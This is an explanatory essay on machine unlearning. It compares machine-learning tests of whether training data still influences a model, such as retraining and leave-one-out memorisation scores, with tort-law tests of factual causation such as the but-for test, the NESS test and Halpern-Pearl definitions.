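# When a trained model still contains someone's data: machine-learning measures of influence and the causation tests of tort law

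## What it means to ask whether a model still contains a piece of data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data, or chosen knowledge, no longer has an effect. People ask developers to erase their personal data, and in the European Union they can invoke the right to erasure in the GDPR, the data protection law. Developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from their models, such as how to make a toxin or break into a computer network. In both cases, someone has to test whether the data still influences the model. Computer scientists have proposed several tests, which can give different answers about the same model. Courts face a similar difficulty in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, where they have long had to decide whether one thing caused another, even when a result had more causes than it needed.

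### How training turns examples into parameters

A neural network, the type of model behind today's chatbots and image generators, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It does not store its training examples as separate records, as the phrase "still contains" might suggest. Training starts with random parameter values. A program runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next batch. In a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it.

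*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training as reducing the error on a finite set of examples, and learning as reducing the expected error on the whole distribution those examples came from. A model that has learned generalises, meaning that it does well on cases outside its training data. In the same parameters, it may also memorise a piece of training data, storing it so that someone can extract a near-exact copy.

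*Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results for a language model with 69 billion parameters after 5 trillion tokens of training. A one-page letter of 500 tokens would make up one ten-billionth of that text. The smaller research model in *EMO* (2026) has 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Training does not set aside any parameter for the letter. The batch containing the letter changes many parameters at once, later batches change them again, and the size and direction of each change depend on the parameter values that earlier batches produced.

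Each example in a training dataset has an address, like a record in a database, so someone can find it and delete it. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can pick out one training example among the finished model's parameters and delete it. Deleting an example from the dataset after training does not change the model.

Some researchers have tried to find the parameters tied to particular data and change only those. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, report an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions worked just as well. An edit that stops a model from producing something therefore doesn't show where the model had stored it, though the knowledge may still have a location in the network.

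### Forget set, retain set and retraining

The training data to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. The most direct way to remove the forget set from a model is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. The letter cannot have affected the new model's parameters if it was never in the new model's training data.

Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", but it is expensive, and a developer with thousands of erasure requests might have to do it repeatedly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, describes exact unlearning as computationally infeasible for large language models. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, question this. They point to Stability AI, which removed explicit images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and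 retrained from scratch for version 2.0. Retraining was possible because the company was willing to pay for it. However, that was one planned new version of an image model, and a steady stream of individual requests to the developer of a very large language model would be a different burden.

Most unlearning methods therefore start from the existing model and try to reach, at lower cost, the place where retraining would have led. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the usual definition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and D∖F the retain set. Training involves chance, since the starting values and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The target is for this reason a probability distribution over models. An unlearning procedure is exact if

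distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(D∖F)

for every dataset and every forget set. Looser definitions allow a small gap between the two sides.

A model can satisfy this definition perfectly and still answer questions about the forget set correctly, since unlearning in this sense removes only what the model had because it trained on that set. A model retrained without a correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat will very probably still recognise that cat, because it has learned from all the other cat photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph wrongly labelled "chair". A model trained on it may learn to answer "chair" for that photograph, but a model trained without it would not. They also distinguish an example's influence on the model's answer about that same example from its influence on answers about other examples.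 The mislabelled photograph may strongly affect the model's answer about that photograph but hardly affect its answers about others.

### Removal and suppression

Suppression means making a model less likely to output something without removing what it learned. The simplest kind leaves the parameters unchanged. When users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, found that it produced code nearly identical to public code, Microsoft and GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches. Aslam and colleagues note that the model behind the filter kept the patterns it had learned. Other methods change the parameters, for instance by training the model to reply "I don't know" to certain questions.

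It can be hard to tell whether a method removes data or only suppresses it. A common technique, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set, so that each step increases the model's error. Its inventors meant it to remove data, but Ren and colleagues review evidence that it mostly suppresses it. In one experiment, researchers compared a network's internal activity on questions about fictional authors from the forget set, from the retain set, and from a set never used in training. Before unlearning, the activity was similar for all three. Afterwards, it was still similar for the retained and unused questions but very different for the forget-set questions. If unlearning had removed the data, the activity for the forget-set questions should have resembled that for the unused ones. Adding a forget-set question to an ordinary question also spoiled the answer to the ordinary one, as if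 the forget-set material had become a trigger for ignorance. These results are hard to reconcile with removal, though they are weaker evidence about facts a model learns in its main training, because the researchers had added the fictional authors to a finished model using a small dataset.

Whether suppression is enough depends on the complaint. Ren and colleagues think it is enough in many commercial settings, provided the model does not produce the material in expected use. Aslam and colleagues respond by analogy that if a state gathers detailed records of its citizens' movements, promising never to use them does not answer the objection that the state should not have them. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole may need to keep the information that the filter hides.

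Researchers use the word "unlearning" in different ways. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, use it only for methods that change a model's parameters, which excludes output filters. Bogen and colleagues say the field now uses it for both removal and suppression.

### Erasing a source and removing an ability

An erasure request concerns specific data tied to a person, such as a letter or a set of pictures, so in principle someone can list the data to be forgotten (the forget set) before changing the model. Removing dangerous knowledge means removing an ability, regardless of its source. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) calls the first data-level unlearning and the second concept-level unlearning.

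Someone must decide what an ability includes before a model can be made to lose it. Removing knowledge of bomb-making, for example, could mean refusing only step-by-step instructions or losing the relevant chemistry as well. Yoon and colleagues raise this question and conclude that such requests are matters of policy, for which a dataset cannot determine the answer. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues draw a similar distinction but use the term the opposite way. They call the removal of given examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set holds only samples. Their standard for unlearning is a model retrained without *any* example of the behaviour, whether or not the forget set listed it. The two tasks coincide when the forget set includes every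 such example.

They seldom coincide in practice. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that developers must turn the knowledge they want to remove into forget data before applying any method, and that the original training data is often unavailable. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the texts researchers use as a forget set may never have been in the training data. They also concede that some abilities fit no version of the definition. A network may learn to detect edges in images, for example, from many different kinds of picture, so no natural subset of the data accounts for that ability.

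Confusing the tasks causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on corrupted training data in which methods built to remove known examples failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. The tasks can also conflict. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from a competitor's model. Yoon and colleagues argue that, under the retraining definition, erasing those solutions means the model must also lose any general mathematical skill it gained from them. Yet the same definition lets a model keep a dangerous fact that it would have learned anyway from other documents.

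*ConceptGuard* (2026) gives two reasons why developers cannot always rely on keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Hazardous knowledge often enters through text gathered from across the web or through later training by other companies, where developers have limited control over what gets through. And when a concept has both harmful and harmless uses, filtering it out also removes the harmless ones.

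### Four senses of "influence"

People who disagree about whether data still influences a model are sometimes talking about different things.

Someone who asks whether a model still contains a letter may be asking about its parameters. This is the most sensitive sense of the question, since almost any training example changes some parameters slightly. But two training runs on identical data also end with different parameters, so a difference between two models does not by itself show that the letter had an effect.

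Someone who asks whether a model still contains a piece of data may be asking about one output, meaning either the model's reply to a particular prompt or the probability of a particular reply. Most evaluations of unlearning work at this level because it is easy to measure. The choice between the reply and its probability matters because, as Ren and colleagues note, a model may fail to give the "forgotten" answer and still assign it a high probability. The answer can then turn up when the system picks its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do.

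They may also mean every output the model could produce for any user, a much wider range that includes some outputs with little connection to the forget set. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a certain phone number may still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A user may also supply part of the answer, for example by typing in a person's address and age, from which the model infers that person's health using data about similar people. The outputs also depend on how hard the user tries. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, an attacker recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding computer-optimised strings of characters to the prompts. A stronger attack, which alters the numerical form of the prompt directly, can draw out text that the model never trained on, so its success doesn't show what the model contained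 beforehand.

Finally, they may mean what the model can quickly relearn. Ren and colleagues describe unlearned models that regained the missing information after a little further training on related but harmless text. Such a model might pass every test of its outputs and still need only a little more training to produce the material. This matters most when outsiders can train the model themselves, as they can when a developer publishes the parameters.

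### Four cases

Four invented cases put these distinctions to work.

**Case A** is a patient's letter that gives a name and a diagnosis and appears once in a language model's training data. The patient asks the developer to erase it. The forget set is clearly this letter, but it is less clear how much a single page affects a model of this size. Aslam and colleagues imagine a man, Dorian, whom strangers falsely accused of fraud in a few forum threads. Because his name is unusual, the model links it strongly to the accusations and repeats them. The patient's letter might have a similar effect on the model, or almost none.

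**Case B** is a news story about a named person, who wants it removed from the model. The training data holds hundreds of copies and paraphrases of the story. Here even the forget set is open to dispute, since it might be the one article the person complained about, every copy of it, or every text that gives the same facts in other words. Bogen and colleagues raise a similar question about photographs, asking whether a request covers family pictures and shots with the person in the background. If only one copy is removed, the story remains in the others. A result is *overdetermined* when it has more causes than it needs, so that removing any one of them changes nothing.

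**Case C** concerns an illustrator who can list all 200 of her or his pictures in the training data of an image generator, where they sit among millions of similar ones. The others are independent works by other people, not copies as in the news story, but the model may learn much the same style from them. Artists have objected to the use of their work in training Stable Diffusion, and when Stability AI retrained without explicit images, it left those artists' work in. Bogen and colleagues describe a related puzzle with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It still produces something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own holiday photographs with the character in them.

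**Case D** concerns a hazardous technique whose parts are scattered across thousands of scientific papers, none of which matters alone. A model trained on them can put the parts together. No author has asked the developer to erase anything, but the developer wants to remove the ability. It has no list of documents to start from, since each paper is harmless by itself and most are useful. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about school chemistry. A student who has mastered the curriculum could work out the formulas of toxic molecules, but few people would want a model that knew no chemistry.

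## How tort law decides that one thing caused another

Courts have long faced the same problem that the duplicated news story raises. In tort law, the plaintiff (the person who brings the claim) must show that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the harm. Sometimes two people each do enough to cause all of the harm, yet under the usual test, neither of them caused it. To replace this test, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several others, which sometimes lead to different results.

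### Factual causation and the scope of liability

A court has to decide whether the conduct contributed to the harm, which lawyers call factual causation, and whether the defendant should have to pay for that harm, which they call the scope of liability. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, give an example in which the two answers would probably differ. Someone recklessly throws a stone, which stuns a bird. The bird falls into a smokestack, catches fire, flies out and drops into a fireworks factory. The explosion shakes a flowerpot off a windowsill ten blocks away, and the pot lands on the plaintiff's head. The throw was a factual cause of the injury, but a court would probably not hold the thrower liable, because nobody could have foreseen such a result.

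Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, warn that one limit on liability closely resembles a test of causation. Even when a defendant caused the harm, a court may excuse them because something else, for which nobody was responsible, would almost certainly have caused it anyway. The court does this because it considers it unfair to make the defendant pay, not because it finds that the defendant's conduct had no effect.

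### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. This is by far the most common test of factual causation in English-speaking countries, according to *Causation in the Law* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The standard English illustration is Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee, reported in 1969. Three night watchmen went to a hospital because they were vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning some hours later. The judge found that the hospital had been negligent, but the widow's claim failed because he also found that her husband would have died even with proper care, as nobody could have given him the antidote in time.

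The test compares what happened with an imagined alternative, which someone has to specify. Wright and Puppe ask how fast a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the limit would otherwise have been going, or whether the driver would have been playing golf instead. Courts usually change only the wrongful part of the conduct and leave everything else as it was. Even so, the answer can be a guess. In one American case, the captain of a barge with no life preservers fell overboard and drowned, and the court had to consider whether anyone would have thrown him one in time and within his reach.

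The test also counts a great many things as causes. Oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and so perhaps was Henry VIII's obesity. Lawyers can accept this because limits on the scope of liability later exclude most such causes. They have more trouble with cases where too few things pass the test.

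### When either fire would have been enough

Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. If the first person had not started a fire, the house would have burned down anyway, so that fire fails the but-for test. The second fire fails for the same reason. Under this test, neither person's act caused the house to burn down. The result is overdetermined, as it was with the many copies of the news story.

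American courts faced merging fires in Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway (1920) and Kingston v Chicago & Northwestern Railway (1927). In each case a railway's fire joined another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property, and the court held the railway liable. Lawyers often cite the two cases together as examples of fires that were each sufficient to cause the destruction. Wright (2001) points out in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that this seems to have been established only in Kingston. In Anderson, the plaintiff only had to show that the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the destruction.

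Some defenders of the but-for test describe the harm in more detail. The house would have burned down in any case, but perhaps not at that minute or with that pattern of debris. Wright and Puppe reply that this makes it possible to prove anything. If the description of an accident includes the hat the victim was wearing, the hat becomes a cause of the accident so described. Likewise, even one copy of a news story among hundreds is very probably a but-for cause of a trained model's exact parameters.

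Others apply the test to both fires together, since the house would have survived if neither had occurred. But a real cause paired with an irrelevant fact would also pass this test, and the method does not distinguish a fire that burned the house from one that arrived too late. The legal scholar Friedrich Toepel accepts the odd conclusion that neither fire is individually a cause, while the philosopher David Lewis thought people had no firm opinions about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, however, that common-law courts universally impose liability when each of two culpable people did something sufficient for the harm.

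### The NESS test

Most of the alternatives start from an idea in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). To burn down a house, a fire needs oxygen, dry fuel along its path, the right wind, no heavy rain and a house still standing when it arrives. Mill regarded the whole set of conditions, including the fire, as the cause, because only the whole set is sufficient for the result.

The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré turned this into a test for particular events in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They treated a condition as causally relevant if it was needed to complete a set of conditions sufficient for the result, even if another such set was also present. In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie published a similar idea under the name INUS, for an "insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition". Wright and Puppe show that Mackie used the idea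 only to describe general causal laws, although he is often credited with the legal test. For particular events he kept to the but-for test, so he held that two merged fires were jointly a cause of the damage but that neither fire was a cause individually.

Richard Wright revived Hart and Honoré's version in 1985 and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the version Wright later adopted, a condition contributed to a result exactly when it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. Because the conditions must have existed, the set cannot include things that only might have happened. The condition must also be necessary to the set. Otherwise, a ribbon in the hair of the person who lit the fire would count as a cause of the fire, since adding a ribbon to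 a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

The but-for test is a special case. The two tests agree if only one sufficient set was available, because anything necessary to that set was also necessary to the result. They can give different answers when more than one set was available.

Hart and Honoré seem to have assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the result or sufficient without its competitors. Wright dropped this assumption, as did Ingeborg Puppe, who had independently reached a similar test in Germany. If three people vote for a motion that needs two votes, no single vote is necessary or sufficient. But each vote is a cause because it and one other vote form a sufficient set in which both are necessary. The same reasoning applies to harms with many small contributors.

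### Merging fires and late fires, step by step

Let A mean that one person's fire is burning towards the house, B that the other person's is, and E that the house burns down. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and take the oxygen, fuel and weather for granted. If either fire is enough, then

E = A or B.

The fires could equally be two copies of a news story, if a model would learn the story from either one.

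Lawyers call it duplicative causation when both fires arrive together, so that A = 1 and B = 1. A is not a but-for cause, because if A were 0, E would still be 1 due to B. Under the NESS test, A is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for E. The set {A = 1} is sufficient, because E is then 1 whatever the value of B. A is necessary to that set, because removing it leaves the empty set, which does not guarantee E, since both fires might have been absent. The same reasoning applies to B, so both fires are causes under the NESS test.

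This argument leaves the second fire, B, out of the chosen set of conditions. Wright and Puppe deny that this means assuming B did not exist. We still have to check B against the other facts, in case it stopped the first fire from causing the harm.

Pre-emption is different. Suppose fire A burns the house down and fire B arrives an hour later to find only ashes. The equation E = A or B is still correct, because either fire would have destroyed the house if it had been the only one. But the equation treats the fires alike, so it cannot show which of them did the damage. The model needs two more facts. Let A* mean that fire A reaches a standing house, and B* that fire B does. Then

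A* = A

B* = B and not A*

E = A* or B*.

With both fires burning, A* is 1, B* is 0 and E is 1. Both fires still fail the but-for test. Without fire A, fire B would have reached the house while it was standing and burned it, and without fire B, fire A would still have burned it. Under the NESS test, fire A is now a cause because it brings about A*, which is sufficient for E. Fire B is not a cause because it could have destroyed the house only through B*, which never happened, so the set of conditions it needed was incomplete.

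Asking whether the house would have burned *when* it did rescues the but-for test in the case of the two fires, but not in general. In a well-known puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and a second, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, perhaps later than the poison would have killed him. The second enemy caused the death without making it happen sooner.

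### Sections 26 and 27, and the decline of "substantial factor"

American courts long dealt with these cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The phrase got much of its influence from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Institute publishes summaries of case law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. The first *Restatement of Torts* (1934) and the second (1965) used "substantial factor" for both factual causation and the scope of liability. Courts were to decide whether a factor was substantial by considering such things as the number of other factors and the lapse of time.

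People reach the right answer about merging fires with the phrase "substantial factor" only because it lets them follow their intuitions. "Factor" restates the question of causation, and "substantial" adds a judgement of importance. The older term "proximate cause" was no clearer. In a study of jury instructions that Wright cites, almost a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood it, and some thought it meant an "approximate cause".

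The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) abandoned "substantial factor" and separated the two questions. Under the but-for test in Section 26, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Section 27 adds a rule for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time had the others been absent, each counts as a factual cause. Merging fires satisfy this rule because, without fire B, fire A would be a but-for cause of the destruction, and vice versa.

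The Institute's official comments rely on the NESS test, but Wright and Puppe complain that section 27 does not state it. The section's test is what an act *would* have caused without the others, and a fire that arrived too late would also have destroyed the house on its own. The words "at the same time" may exclude that fire, but their meaning is unclear. The comments limit section 27 to duplicative causes and leave pre-emption to section 26, whose but-for test does not count even the fire that burned the house as a cause.

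Courts have moved away from "substantial factor" unevenly. California's highest court kept it in Mitchell v Gonzales (1991), though it rejected "proximate cause" as confusing. The highest court of Massachusetts returned to the but-for test for most negligence cases in Doull v Foster (2021). Wright and Puppe write that few courts had heard of the NESS test by 2016, but that those that understood it generally accepted it. A federal appeals court accepted the test in June v Union Carbide (2009), but found that the plaintiffs had not satisfied it.

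Courts do not treat all overdetermined harms alike. When two people each fail to do something needed to prevent a harm, and either failure alone is enough to cause it, courts mostly hold neither liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The NESS test therefore describes how courts handle fires better than how they handle omissions.

Wright concedes that jurors could not be expected to apply the full technical test. He suggests that they first ask whether the conduct was necessary for the injury. If it was not, they should ask whether it would have been sufficient without the competing causes. If it would not have been, they should ask whether it played any part in a causal sequence that was actually completed.

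### Formal definitions and where they disagree

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to state these ideas precisely with structural equations, like the ones for the fires above. Each variable stands for a fact, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. An analyst can set a variable to a new value and work out how the others would change, if at all.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates Wright's test into this language. A set of facts is sufficient for E if the equation for E gives the actual result whatever values the remaining variables take. C is then a *direct* NESS cause of E if there is a set W of other facts such that:

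- C and everything in W actually occurred;
- C and W together are sufficient for E;
- W without C is not sufficient for E.

C is a NESS cause of E if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

Chains of causes sometimes give strange results. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, so the boulder is a NESS cause of the hiker's survival. Beckers's own definition, counterfactual NESS, adds a condition to prevent this. There must be some alternative to C that would not have led to the same result along the same path, or along part of it. The boulder does not meet this condition, because its absence would have led to the hiker's survival directly, without the ducking. The condition is still weaker than the but-for test, because the alternative may lead to the same result by a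 different path. Beckers considers a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Without the trainee's shot, the victim would still have died, but from the supervisor's shot, so the trainee's shot is a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl started from the but-for test instead. Under the 2005 version of their definition, C is a cause of E if E would depend on C after some other facts are changed. When two fires merge and burn a house, fire A is a cause because, without fire B, the house would burn only if fire A were there. The definition also limits which changes are allowed. With C in place, E must still occur if only some of the changes are made, or if facts on the path from C to E are restored to their actual values. This limit stops a fire that arrives after the house has burned from counting as a cause. The earlier fire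 does count, because the house would survive if that fire were absent and the later one still never reached a standing house.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) made the rule simpler and stricter. The analyst may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. In the pre-emption case, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that fire B never reached a standing house. The house then survives without fire A, so A is a cause. When the fires merge, however, holding actual facts fixed cannot make the house's destruction depend on A alone. The cause is the two fires together, and each is only "part of a cause". Halpern regards this as an advantage because it distinguishes fires that were each enough from fires that were both needed.

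The definitions can also disagree about something that did nothing. For example, a lamp might have two circuits and a switch that selects one of them. When the second circuit lights the lamp, an intact wire in the first carries no current and is not a NESS cause of the light. But the 2005 definition counts the wire as a cause, because the analyst may imagine the switch in the other position. Beckers uses equations of this form to show that the two approaches differ.

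| Possible cause | NESS | Beckers's counterfactual NESS | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two merging fires | Cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| The fire that arrives first | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The fire that arrives too late | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| The boulder, for the hiker's survival | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
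| The unused wire, for the lamp's light | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

Under the but-for test, nothing in the table is a cause.

Scholars disagree even about how to formalise NESS. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) treats a set of facts as sufficient only if it guarantees the result in every background situation the model allows, and still does so when the analyst adds other true facts. Beckers objects that this misses some plain but-for causes. Suppose the trainee does not fire and the supervisor does. The supervisor's shot kills the victim, who would have lived without it. But somebody always shoots in this model, so the death is guaranteed even when the set is empty, and the shot is not necessary to make the set sufficient.

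All these definitions depend on which facts the analyst puts into the model, as the late fire showed. Even the right equations may not be enough. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into a victim's coffee after an assassin has already decided not to poison it. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the case has the same form as the merging fires, E = A or B. Yet most people who call both fires causes would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. This brings the verdict closer to common opinion, but people may disagree about what is normal.

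### What makes a set "sufficient"?

Critics of the NESS test have focused on the word "sufficient". Halpern argues that Wright never defined it clearly enough, and illustrates the problem with one of Wright's own examples. Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, and the poisoning is necessary to that set. Under the test, Paula's poison would then be a cause of Victoria's death.

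Wright answered that the set must include Victoria's being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because given the poisoned tea, Victoria will either die of the poison or already be dead when it takes effect. It is also unclear where the list of conditions should stop. It might have to include the fact that Victoria was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

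Wright responded to this kind of criticism by distinguishing *causal* sufficiency from merely guaranteeing the result. A causal law lists conditions in its "if" part and what they bring about in its "then" part. A set of conditions is causally sufficient only when every condition in the "if" part was actually present. The law for death by poisoning requires the victim to be alive when the poison acts, and the law for destruction by fire requires the house to be standing when the fire arrives. Paula's poison and the late fire each guaranteed that kind of result, but neither completed the process its law describes.

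Fumerton and Kress think this reply risks being circular, because an account of causation is not very illuminating if it relies on a special kind of sufficiency that only causes have. The objection has philosophical force, since Wright's causal laws already include a direction from cause to effect. It is less damaging to NESS as a test for courts, because a judge can learn from a chemist how poison kills, without any theory of causation, and then ask whether each step took place. Beckers adds that structural equations are in the same position, because Pearl also treats the mechanisms they describe as causal from the start.

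The difficulty matters in practice when nobody knows the relevant laws, or when the process involves chance. Fumerton and Kress argue that NESS presupposes a world without chance, in which conditions guarantee results. Wright and Puppe, who agree on most things, disagree about partly random processes such as the development of cancer. Puppe would count a condition as a cause if it raised the probability of the result. Wright objects that this would make anything that merely increased a risk a cause of the harm that followed. The choice would matter for neural networks too, because training is partly random.

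### Why someone wants to know the cause

Jane Stapleton, a tort scholar, accepts much of the NESS test but doubts that there is a single concept of causation for it to capture. In *Choosing What We Mean by "Causation" in the Law* (2008), she argues that people use causal language to answer many different questions, and that the right question depends on why they are asking. After a house fire, an engineer may want to know how the flames spread, an insurer what was unusual, and a neighbour who was to blame. Each may name a different cause without contradicting the others. The law therefore has to choose, in light of its own purposes, which question its causal language should answer.

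Stapleton uses a broad notion of "involvement", which covers merging fires as well as but-for causes. To test whether a factor was involved, one imagines removing other factors until the harm might still have happened with that factor but would not have happened without it. For example, the house would still burn if fire B were removed, but not if fire A were removed as well, so fire A was involved. Wright finds this test less simple than it looks, because the result depends on which factors one removes and in what order.

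Wright and Stapleton disagree more deeply about the role purposes should play in questions of causation. For Wright, whether a fire contributed to the loss of a house is an empirical question with the same answer whoever asks it, and purposes matter only when a court decides who should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some support to Stapleton. If the aim of tort law is to discourage harmful conduct, as many economists believe, it might make sense to treat whatever raises the probability of harm as a cause. If the aim is to make wrongdoers repair the harm they did, courts need to know what actually produced it. Wright seems right that the facts do not change with the purpose. But someone must still decide which effect to ask about, and a patient who wants a letter erased has a different reason for asking than a developer who fears that a model will help someone make a weapon.

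### Intervening acts

An intervening act is something another person does after the defendant's conduct that helps cause the harm. It may relieve the defendant of liability, in which case it is traditionally said to "break the chain of causation". The phrase is misleading because the defendant's conduct may still be a but-for cause. In the two-stage scheme, an intervening act usually limits the scope of liability.

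The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions that courts in the common-law world generally require for a later act to have this effect. The act must contribute significantly to the harm, and the person must act voluntarily, without coercion and for reasons that the defendant did not supply. That person must also be a responsible adult and seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm, as carelessness is normally not enough.

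The High Court of Australia considered a careless intervening act in March v Stramare (1991). At about one in the morning, a man parked a truck along the centre line of a wide street to load it, leaving its hazard lights on. A driver who had been drinking and was going too fast ran into the back of it and was injured. The driver sued, and the trial judge held him 70% responsible and the defendants 30%. An appeal court decided that the driver's negligence was the real cause. The High Court restored the original judgment because the risk that a careless driver would hit the truck was part of what made it negligent to park there, so the driver's carelessness did not release the defendants.

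The judges reached this result for different reasons. Chief Justice Mason refused to treat the but-for test as the only test of causation and relied partly on common sense, which left room for value judgements within causation. Justice McHugh preferred to use the but-for test for causation and to deal openly with any further limits as matters of policy. New South Wales later adopted a similar division in its Civil Liability Act 2002. Its courts must now decide separately whether the negligence was a necessary condition of the harm (with an allowance for exceptional cases) and whether the defendant's liability should extend to that harm.

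## The view that data counts only if the model would differ without it

The but-for test gives an odd result for merging fires, but in machine learning it can be run as an experiment. A developer can remove a letter from the training data, train a new model and compare it with the old one, whereas a court cannot rerun the night of a fire with one of the fires missing. Some researchers treat this comparison as the test of influence, so that a piece of data counts only if the model, or a particular output, would have been different without it.

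### The leave-one-out effect

Leave-one-out retraining means training a model on all the data except one item. Let D be the training data, z one item in it, and v something measurable about the trained model, such as the probability that it completes a patient's name with the right diagnosis. The leave-one-out effect of z on v is

effect of z = average v under Train(D) − average v under Train(D∖{z}).

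The formula uses averages because two training runs on the same data differ by chance. Suppose models trained with the patient's letter give the diagnosis an average probability of 0.30, and models trained without it give 0.02. The effect is 0.28, so most of the 0.30 probability would not exist but for the letter. If both averages were 0.02, the letter would have made no difference to this output.

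This view applies the but-for test to training. For a burned house, v is 1 if the house burns down and 0 if it doesn't, so the effect is 1 for a but-for cause and 0 for anything else. For a model, the effect can take any value in between, so someone has to decide how small an effect to ignore.

There is a good case for the test. It compares the model with one trained the same way but without the one item, whereas a court may have to guess what would otherwise have happened. The test also distinguishes relying on a work from merely resembling it. An image generator may produce something like an illustrator's work because it learned from that work or because it learned from similar pictures by other people. Looking at the pictures won't show which, but retraining the model without the illustrator's work might.

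The test also fits the retraining definition of machine unlearning. If training with the letter and training without it lead to the same distribution of models, the developer meets that definition without changing the model. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee of privacy, uses a similar comparison. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms of the worst-case difference between models trained on two datasets that differ in a single example.

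### Why rare examples score high

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured this effect in image classifiers, models that assign each picture a label such as "cat". They defined a training picture's memorisation score as the chance that a model trained on all the data gives the picture its training label, minus the chance that a model trained without that picture does so.

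An ordinary photograph of a cat might score 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. A photograph of a hairless cat taken from above might score 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, because nothing else in the data looks like it. The cat photograph wrongly labelled "chair" would also score high.

Feldman had already proposed an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Many kinds of data have a "long tail" of rare cases that together make up a large share of the total. A model may see only one example of a rare kind, and it has to memorise that example to do well on similar cases later. It also memorises mistakes, because it can't distinguish them from useful rare examples.

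Testing this by strict leave-one-out retraining was infeasible. Estimating one picture's score to within about 0.1 takes around 100 training runs, so a dataset of 50,000 pictures would need around five million. Feldman and Zhang instead trained models on random subsets containing 70% of the data. Each picture was in some subsets and missing from others, so they could use the same models to estimate every picture's score. They needed 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

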